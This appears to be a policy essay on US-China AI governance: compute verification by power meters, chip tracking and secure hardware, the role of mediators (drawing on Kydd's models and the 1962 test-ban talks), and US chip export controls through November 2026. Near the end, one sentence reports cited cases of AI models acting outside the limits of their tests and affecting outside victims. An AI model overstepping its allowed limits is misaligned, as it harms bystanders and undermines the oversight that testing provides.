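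Other checks reveal less. Scher and Thiergart favour splitting chips into small groups, of perhaps 128, with slow connections between them. The groups could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would examine cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and the method needs only minor changes to existing technology. However, the limits might also prevent legitimate users from working with images or video.

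### What power meters can show

Training an AI model draws electricity in a different pattern from running one, so inspectors may be able to tell the two apart with a meter, without access to the code. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that this would work against a determined state. They thought it more feasible for inspectors to record the pattern of approved work during temporary access to the code, then check later that the pattern had not changed.

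Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip, recorded 23.4 hours of current and fitted a detector only to examples of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training disguised as something else. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson cites two other tests from 2026 that identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy.

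These results are good, but they come from a small model on one chip. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording is faulty, the detector may miss training and give no warning.

A meter on the whole building would be less intrusive than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. In large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. The method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator did not try to hide them, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. It still detected at least 87 per cent from a full day of data under the most effective concealment tested. The meter needs only two readings a second. But the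 study had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

A meter of this kind is the closest thing in AI to the missile sensor of 1987. It checks one thing and reveals little beyond how much power the site uses and when. That information may be sensitive at a military site, but it is much less sensitive than a model's weights.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

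None of these methods helps with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and account for it from then on. Searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but Scher and Thiergart consider it less reliable. Satellites can show a large new building with its own power supply, but probably not whether its computers are for AI.

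The trade-off is probably worst in the search for hidden sites. Inspectors might ask to enter military bases or intelligence facilities that have nothing to do with AI, much as they asked to enter Saddam's palaces. Watching the factories would also be sensitive for China. American export controls are meant to slow its progress in making chips, and inspectors would see exactly how far it had come.

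The two countries would therefore worry about different steps. American companies have more to lose from checks on what chips compute, since many of their Chinese rivals publish their weights anyway. The Chinese government is more secretive about factories and military sites. Coe and Vaynman found a similar pattern in the Cold War, when the more open United States usually favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

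### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, used published research and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent sources of evidence. They call these sources layers because each could in principle cover every step from declared work to hidden sites, and a weakness in one need not affect the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
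|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Shows the most about what chips do | Each side must trust the other's suppliers; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers check declared work against it | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers and tamper-proof sensors |
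| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report breaches confidentially | Ready to use, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether staff can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Needs no permission | Hard for others to confirm |

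Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in checks on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but states will probably be able to get around the three that rely on hardware until engineers solve a long list of problems. Some of this work has begun since 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, outlines a device that would record a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. The device is still only a design, and it does not address undeclared sites.

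### Chips with built-in guarantees

A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would place a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could confirm that the chip had been used within the rules, or block uses that would break them, without revealing the model to anyone.

This would nearly remove the trade-off if both countries trusted the processor, but each would suspect the other of hiding a back door in it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the rivals design it together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in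 every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a bad device in a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same calculation, examining one in 200 would raise the chance to more than 99 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Aarne and Petrie say only that a basic system could grow relatively quickly and that very high assurance would take longer. Both estimates assume strong political support.

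### Whether there is enough time

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself, and said it would probably be good to slow development if the world could do so effectively. This would require companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) supports the attempt but argues that Anthropic understated the obstacles.

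One problem with verification is the time it takes to develop. Anthropic conceded that earlier verification regimes "took decades to build", while Goldstein says the breakthrough the company fears may be about two years away. Anthropic also acknowledged that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued training during a pause could take the lead. Goldstein adds that Anthropic never mentioned China, and that a global pause is impossible without it. Goldstein sees Beijing's interest in safeguards as largely a way to blunt the American advantage, but the article offers no evidence for this.

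If the two-year estimate is right, the objection is a strong one against the more advanced proposals. Guarantee processors would take most of that time to design and test, and manufacturers would then need perhaps another year to produce and install them. But an estimate of decades may be too pessimistic. Work on the narrower inspections in the 1987 missile treaty began only in 1986, although it drew on long experience of earlier talks.

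Coarser checks could start sooner. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so governments that were frightened enough could count chips, install cameras and restrict network connections without waiting for new hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off chips when inspectors could not tell what they were doing, and to let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Switching chips off reveals almost nothing about the models, but it could halt valuable services, and Scher and Thiergart would reserve it for emergencies and transitions.

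Coe and Vaynman's model supports the case for coarse checks, because detection only has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive. The largest training runs also last for months, so if a power meter exposed a forbidden run within a day, the other side could respond long before the run finished. The argument is much weaker for undeclared sites, where inspectors would have no meter, and it fails if a run small enough to escape notice could bring a decisive advantage.

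That last danger will grow because chips are becoming faster and more plentiful, and better training methods get more out of each one. A fixed cap on computing will therefore exclude less and less. Baker and colleagues doubt that any such limit can hold indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against abilities that will eventually spread.

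## Mediators and other third parties

A country that both rivals accept could do some of this checking for them. Its inspectors might enter an American or Chinese data centre and report only whether the operator had broken the rules, so neither government would have to admit the other's experts. Outsiders can also help while the rivals are negotiating, or if one of them breaks the agreement, and each of these jobs requires different qualities.

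### Five roles for a third party

| Role | What the third party does | What the rivals give up | Obstacle it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Provides a place to meet and carries messages | Almost nothing | Missing information, if the rivals choose to share it |
| Mediator | Also suggests terms and advises each side about the other | Some control over which proposals they discuss | Missing information and mistrust |
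| Arbitrator | Rules on a disputed question | The right to settle that question themselves | Mistrust of each other's judgement |
| Inspector | Checks whether each side is complying | Some secrecy | Missing information, and the mistrust it causes |
| Guarantor | Acts against a side that breaks the agreement | Some freedom to break it | The commitment problem |

Great powers have occasionally accepted third parties even in the more demanding roles, such as arbitrator. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards. Britain paid, but the arbitrators could not have forced it to, so the ruling worked only because Britain preferred to keep its promise to abide by it.

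A guarantor needs both strength and the will to use it. At Locarno in 1925, Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium and the demilitarised zone along the Rhine. This moved the commitment problem from Germany to the guarantors, and when German troops marched into the zone in 1936, neither guarantor took military action.

### Why a neutral mediator's warning may tell a state nothing

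After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade the Argentine generals to withdraw. His envoy told their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight, with American support, if they stayed. Galtieri replied that the British would not fight. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, Russia gave the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, a similar warning about a ground invasion, and he accepted NATO's terms.

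Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig admitted he sympathised with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the warning even if he had thought Britain was bluffing. Russia sided with Serbia, so it had no reason to urge a concession that Serbia could avoid. Some scholars doubt this account of Kosovo, because Russia's aims may no longer have matched Milosevic's by then.

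Kydd's more surprising claim is that a neutral mediator has the same problem as a hostile one. Suppose State A holds 60 per cent of something that State B also wants. A would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost it the equivalent of 30 per cent of the prize. B is as likely as not to be willing to fight over the present division. The mediator has heard something about B's intentions that is right 60 per cent of the time. If A believes the mediator, it will keep about 42 per cent after a warning that B will fight, and 50 per cent after a report that B won't. With these values, which Kydd uses as an illustration, the chance of war is:

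| | Mediator reports that B will fight | Mediator reports that B won't fight |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator has heard that B will fight | 5% | 30% |
| Mediator has heard that B won't fight | 3% | 20% |

The warning would make war less likely if A believed it, whatever the mediator has heard. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore always give it. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the warning and ignores it.

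A mediator will be honest only if it cares about A's concessions as well as about war. If war is as bad for the mediator as for A, Kydd's formulas imply that the mediator must value A's share between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as A does. A mediator that valued it less would exaggerate the danger of war, and one that valued it more would hide a real danger to keep A from conceding anything.

Honest advice does not always reduce the risk of war. In this example the overall chance of war is 12.5 per cent with or without it, because A offers less after good news and more after bad news, and these effects cancel out. The advice is more useful when A would otherwise have conceded nothing, as in Argentina's case.

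Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which a state that had started a crisis did worse if the mediator was its ally. This fits the idea that a state's friends are best placed to win concessions from it, although many of those mediators were great powers that could also have used bribes and threats. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, suggest that democracy can also make a mediator credible. A democratic government that deceives the parties risks exposure by its own press, so it may have reason to be honest even if it is neutral.

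A good mediator of the kind Kydd describes is also hard to find. Haig could judge British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, which is probably also why he sympathised with them. In the AI rivalry, Britain is more likely than Pakistan to know how far Washington is prepared to go, but Beijing would more readily believe Pakistan.

### Honest brokers

A different kind of mediator is needed when a state is unsure whether its rival would keep an agreement, rather than whether the rival would fight without one. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) found that biased mediators are usually ineffective in this situation, and so are mediators who want only cooperation.

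The model has two types of state. A trustworthy state prefers mutual restraint to cheating, as in the trust dilemma, while an untrustworthy one would rather cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator knows something about how each state has behaved before and can vouch for one to the other. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) sets out an earlier version of the model.

In a simplified version, mutual restraint is worth 1 to the mediator, a race is worth 0, and an agreement in which one side cheats the other is worth −2. If the mediator thinks B will cheat with probability *q*, vouching for B is worth:

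(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 1 − 3*q*

The mediator will vouch for B only if *q*, the probability that B will cheat, is below one-third, so A learns something when it does. If the mediator did not mind cheating, vouching would be worth 1 − *q*, which is never negative, so it would vouch for anyone. A mediator who wanted B to win would also vouch for B regardless of *q*. An honest broker must therefore prefer no agreement to one in which either side exploits the other. Kydd adds that a mediator who expects to be needed again has a reputation to protect, which can make up for a slight bias.

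For limits on AI, mistrust is probably the larger problem, because a state that cheats might gain a decisive advantage. The best broker would then be a country with reason to fear domination by either power. A government eager to host the signing ceremony would be a poor choice. The United States Institute of Peace's *Building Trust in Peace Mediation* found that many mediators consider trust important but disagree about what kind is needed and how much is feasible.

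### Where a mediator gets its information

Both of Kydd's models assume that the mediator knows something the rivals do not. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, concluded that a mediator that knows only what the rivals tell it can achieve nothing that they could not have achieved by talking directly.

In their example, war would cost a state either 0.1 or 0.5 of what is in dispute, and only that state knows which. Its rival would offer it 0.4 more if the rival believed the cost was low, because a low cost makes the state readier to fight. A state with the higher cost therefore gains by pretending its cost is low. If it expects the mediator to pass on what it says, it will lie to the mediator as it would to its rival. If what the mediator says does not influence the rival, the state loses nothing by telling the truth, but doing so does not change the outcome.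 The result holds for neutral and biased mediators and for any mediation procedure, as long as the mediator cannot reward or punish the parties.

To test this, Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes, most of them from 1945 to 1984. The odds of a dispute ending were almost three times as high when a third party only helped the two sides to communicate, and about twice as high when it arbitrated or brought about negotiations. When no fact-finding mission had preceded the go-between, the odds were about one and a half times as high, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a useful one. The data therefore support the theory only weakly.

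Better evidence comes from a study by Burcu Savun that Fey and Ramsay cite. The predicted chance of success was 6 per cent for mediators with little information of their own and 40 per cent for those with a lot. In 1990, for example, the American official Robert Gates brought India and Pakistan US intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that neither would gain from a war.

Few countries know more about American or Chinese intentions than the two governments' intelligence services do. Outsiders have a better chance of learning what AI systems can do. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models from both countries, so it knows something about their capabilities without relying on either government's word. Such knowledge could help an inspector or an impartial mediator, but it would not show whether Beijing or Washington was bluffing in a negotiation.

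Fey and Ramsay accept that states may have other reasons to use a go-between. Some states have no embassies in each other's capitals. Some leaders cannot risk being seen talking to an enemy, which is why Norway provided cover for secret talks between Israel and the Palestinians in 1993. Neither reason applies strongly to the United States and China, whose presidents meet in public.

### What "mutually accepted" requires

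To accept a third party, each rival needs a reason to think that it will do its particular job honestly, even when the result is unwelcome. Neutrality is a poor test of whether both will accept it, because they need much less from a host than from an inspector, and a mediator's bias can be an advantage.

Whether each side believes a mediator depends on what the mediator wants and what it knows. One country may be unable to convince both sides, so each might listen to a mediator friendly to it. Kydd notes an exception, in which a single mediator sides with one party on one issue and with the other on a second. A country that wanted strict limits on dangerous models but opposed American chip controls might be in that position.

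The rivals can build in safeguards when they use arbitrators and inspectors. The United States and Britain each named one of the five members of the 1872 tribunal, and the rulers of Italy and Brazil and the president of Switzerland named the others. For AI, each government could help choose the inspectors, approve their equipment and limit what they report.

Both rivals must also accept a third party voluntarily, as with any negotiated rule. A majority of states can create an international body over one rival's objections, and the body may do good work, but it lacks that rival's acceptance. Even consent can be misleading, because a government may publicly welcome a mediator while conceding nothing. Both superpowers did something like this in 1962.

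### The eight non-aligned states in Geneva

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Their talks broke down in January 1962 after 353 meetings, by the count in Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In March a new disarmament committee in Geneva took up the subject. It included eight states outside both alliances: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

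The hardest problem was underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on instruments. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders considered such visits a cover for spying, and in November 1961 had withdrawn their earlier offer to allow a few.

On April 16, 1962, the eight presented a joint memorandum. It proposed that each country run its own observation posts and send the data to an international commission of scientists, some of them perhaps from non-aligned states. If the commission could not explain an event, the country concerned "could invite" the commission to visit the site.

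Each side read those two words as supporting its own policy. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962) records the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, arguing on May 3 that a state could decline to issue an invitation. Arthur Dean, for the United States, maintained that the eight had meant inspections to be obligatory. He also noted that they had left much open, including the commission's size, its voting rules and who would pay for it. Ethiopia's delegate had already explained that the memorandum was an attempt to break the deadlock, not a blueprint for a treaty.

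Both governments claimed to accept the memorandum as a basis for talks. The American delegation described its tactics in a confidential message, the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. By asking detailed questions about the plan, the delegates had created the impression that they were seriously exploring it, while taking care not to abandon any part of the American position. The quarrel over the memorandum's meaning also discouraged the eight from explaining what they had meant, since that would have drawn them into the dispute between East and West. The delegates worried most that Moscow might produce a draft treaty based on the memorandum. A later record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament shows that Dean was still answering Soviet questions after the summer recess about whether Washington accepted the memorandum.

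The eight had some success nonetheless. Moscow had gone from refusing all inspections to accepting visits by invitation, which Tsarapkin presented as a compromise. In a later United Nations debate, one speaker admitted that the parties had not used the memorandum quite as its sponsors intended, but thought it had "certainly unfrozen the situation". The remaining question was how many inspections there would be each year:

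| Date | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections might be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean remembered giving was eight to ten. Khrushchev thought he had made a large concession to meet an American offer, while the Americans thought he had not moved beyond his old figure. A mediator in the room might have prevented the confusion by keeping a record that both sides accepted.

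The eight neutral delegations could not easily have removed the disagreement over inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The same fear of exposure had made Britain oppose inspections between the wars. The eight had no remedy for this fear, and Washington had little reason to rely on them. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* quoted a press report from Geneva that most of the neutral delegates flatly disbelieved the American case for inspections.

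The three nuclear powers settled the matter among themselves by leaving underground tests legal, so none of them had to admit inspectors. After secret messages between their leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963, their negotiators met in Moscow in July and agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each country could monitor with its own equipment. The eight, who had no seat in Moscow, had wanted to end all tests, as a British minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1962).

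Their memorandum kept the subject under discussion at a bad time, and it may have made it easier for Khrushchev to return to the idea of inspections. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments, probably did more to bring about the treaty. Sweden seems to have concluded that outsiders need their own sources of information. It built a large seismic station at Hagfors and in 1976 helped set up an international group of experts in Geneva, whose work contributed to the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban of 1996.

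### Who could fill these roles today

Switzerland and Singapore are the most obvious hosts for talks. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and a year later to negotiate over tariffs. Singapore hosted Trump's first meeting with North Korea's Kim Jong Un in 2018. In 2025 it brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research.

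Singapore also comes close to Kydd's description of an honest broker. It trades heavily with both powers and would suffer if either could dictate terms in Asia. But it has close military ties with the United States, which Beijing might count against it, and it probably has little private information about either side's AI projects. Switzerland is further from the rivalry, so it is a convenient host but has less at stake in the terms.

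The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, including Americans and Chinese, that assesses evidence but has no power to inspect or arbitrate. Because it relies on published research, it will not discover much that the two governments' own experts cannot. It could still give other countries a shared account of the risks and make it harder for either rival to deny them. Its greater weakness is that the two rivals do not both accept it, since the United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. In September Trump told the General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

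The UN Security Council is better known to both governments, which are permanent members. But either could veto any action against itself, so the Council cannot guarantee an agreement between them. Baruch and Gromyko disagreed over the same veto problem in 1946, during negotiations on the international control of atomic energy.

Unofficial dialogues between experts, which diplomats call track II, have been in use longer than any other channel. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. Participants cannot make binding commitments, but they can test ideas that their governments are not ready to propose and learn what worries the other side's specialists.

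The test-ban talks show both the value of unofficial meetings and the risk of misreading them. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, a regular unofficial meeting on nuclear dangers, supported using sealed automatic instruments to record tremors. Khrushchev took up the idea and offered three sites, but he described it as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy answered that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal and that the American scientists, none of whom was a seismologist, had spoken only for themselves. He still called the offer of sites helpful, though insufficient, so the scientists had given the two leaders something to bargain over.

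In July 2026 China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Its supporters see it as a way for developing countries to share in a technology that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", a phrase Roytburg took as a reference to American chip controls.

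Beijing founded the organisation, so Washington could hardly accept it as a mediator or inspector, and for now it looks more like a coalition than a go-between. Kydd's first argument suggests a narrower use: its members could advise Beijing to make a concession, and Beijing might believe them because they are its friends. They would need good information about American intentions and would have to be willing to give Beijing unwelcome advice.

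No third party appears to have a formal role in the US-China talks on AI. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in September 2026, the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other directly of AI incidents that affect national security. The same week, Dario Amodei asked the Security Council to work towards a global alert system. A global system would cover more of the danger. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists recent cases in which models from American companies and from Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests. Some of the victims were in neither country's government and had no access to a private hotline.

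### Why great powers often deal directly

The United States and China need less help from mediators than most rivals do. They have embassies, intelligence services and leaders who can telephone each other, so a mediator who only carries messages adds little. An outsider who learned their secrets could also leak them.

Third parties have aims of their own. The eight wanted to end all nuclear tests, but in 1963 the nuclear powers settled for a treaty that let them keep testing underground. Direct talks also let the great powers pursue aims they would rather not explain to others. In the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, suggests that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China. Kennedy's government also hoped the treaty would put pressure on China. If Beijing remembers this, it may be wary of agreements that others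 reach without it. But when it is one of the two leading powers, it has the same reason to prefer a private bargain that Moscow once had.

Outside help would be most valuable for the commitment problem, but it is also hardest to find there. A guarantor would have to be able to hurt either the United States or China badly enough to change its decision, and no other state can do that alone. Patell and Guest propose keeping American chips in a third country to give a weaker state that power, though it would extend only to the chips on that state's territory.

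Great powers have accepted third-party inspection of other countries more readily than of their own weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building them, and the governments that negotiated the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme left the inspections to the agency. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their own medium-range missiles in 1987, each sent its own inspectors to watch the other.

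## Chip export controls as unilateral enforcement

The most important restriction on Chinese AI today is a US export control that no mediator arranged and Beijing never accepted. Since October 2022, the United States has forbidden companies to supply China with the best AI chips, or the machines for making them, without an American licence.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets the rules, which begin with a performance threshold. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export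 to China, as have some less powerful ones.

An exporter that wants to ship such a chip applies to BIS, which considers the destination, the buyer and the likely use. In some cases officials presume they will refuse, and in others they judge each application separately. They can therefore allow or block the trade without changing the threshold.

TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The United States can still restrict their export through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to foreign-made products if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Hardly anyone can make an advanced chip without these. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of its own American supplies.

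Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their cases was SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials used its records to trace terrorists' money after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

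The hubs in the AI chip industry are Nvidia, TSMC and the few firms that supply design software and chipmaking machines. The US government has direct authority over many of them, but it needs help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the machines.

### From the first controls to the H200

The first rule, of October 7, 2022, restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection speed criterion. In December 2024, BIS added the fast memory that AI chips need to the controls and extended its authority over foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US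 Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

In its last days the Biden administration tried to go much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for close allies and limits for most other countries. It would also have put a new control on the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

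Trump's policy has gone back and forth. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It let sales resume that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. After meeting Xi in October, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change formal in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity that goes to American users (Federal Register, 2026). The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a similar kind of ratio for battleships, but its signatories negotiated it, while the United States set this one alone. The rule also requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment and buyers to keep unauthorised users from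 reaching the chips remotely.

This trade has stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and that Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of H200-family chips in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. Much of the obstacle was Beijing, which had withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. The US licensing policy still seems to be in place. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on November 20 that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

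### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule that narrows this exemption, officially titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The document also states,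 unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its advanced chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.
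- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls.
- Most of the Biden administration's worldwide rule disappears, but the foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies everywhere.

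The rule took effect on November 19, and the public may comment until January 19.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 had 2.7 times that TPP, so the limit would apply even to a training run that was modest by 2024 standards. A company could try to spread its work over several sites, but the rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network. Sites that do not share work could still be used to run models for users, but they would be poorly suited to training one large model.

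Export controls depend heavily on what suppliers know about their customers. Data centres abroad that serve companies from the listed countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, since American officials could learn who rents computing power in Malaysia or Brazil as well as cut off the supply.

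### The five questions applied to the controls

The controls are clearly imposed on the companies that trade in chips, judging by the five questions that distinguish negotiated rules from imposed ones. American officials wrote the controls, decide who has broken them and punish offenders. Nvidia lobbied for the H200 licences, so the controls were open to some influence, but China had no say in drafting them.

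It is harder to say whether the export controls bind China. They do not order the Chinese government or Chinese developers to do anything, and China may train any model it likes with whatever chips it can get. In Schelling's terms, the controls resemble brute force more than compellence, because they can work without changing anyone's mind in Beijing. They are compellence when applied to a data centre in Malaysia, which faces a 90-day deadline and the threat of losing future supplies.

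Washington is enforcing a trade rule unilaterally, but it has not set a standard for how China develops AI. It could set one by offering chips to Chinese developers that pass safety tests. So far, its conditions for buyers cover who uses the chips and where they go, not how safe the resulting models are.

### Self-protection or containment

American officials and their supporters see the controls as ordinary self-protection. No state is obliged to sell a rival equipment that could help it win a war, and the United States and its allies kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union for decades. A Chinese internet company cannot easily refuse the Chinese army, so a chip in its data centre may be put to military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the targets of the 2022 and 2023 rules as advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*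 compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Supporters can add that the controls leave China free to build what it can with its own resources, and that Bessent says Washington wants only to reduce risk, not to separate the two economies. The rules on third countries follow from the same reasoning, because a ban doesn't work if buyers can rent the chips in another country.

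Chinese officials call the policy containment. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the November rule as economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for American law applied abroad. The rule can restrict which customers a data centre in Brazil serves with chips from Taiwan. The restriction depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, not on any link to the army. The American aim also goes beyond weapons. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 rules as intended to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States is targeting China's development as a whole,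 not just its army.

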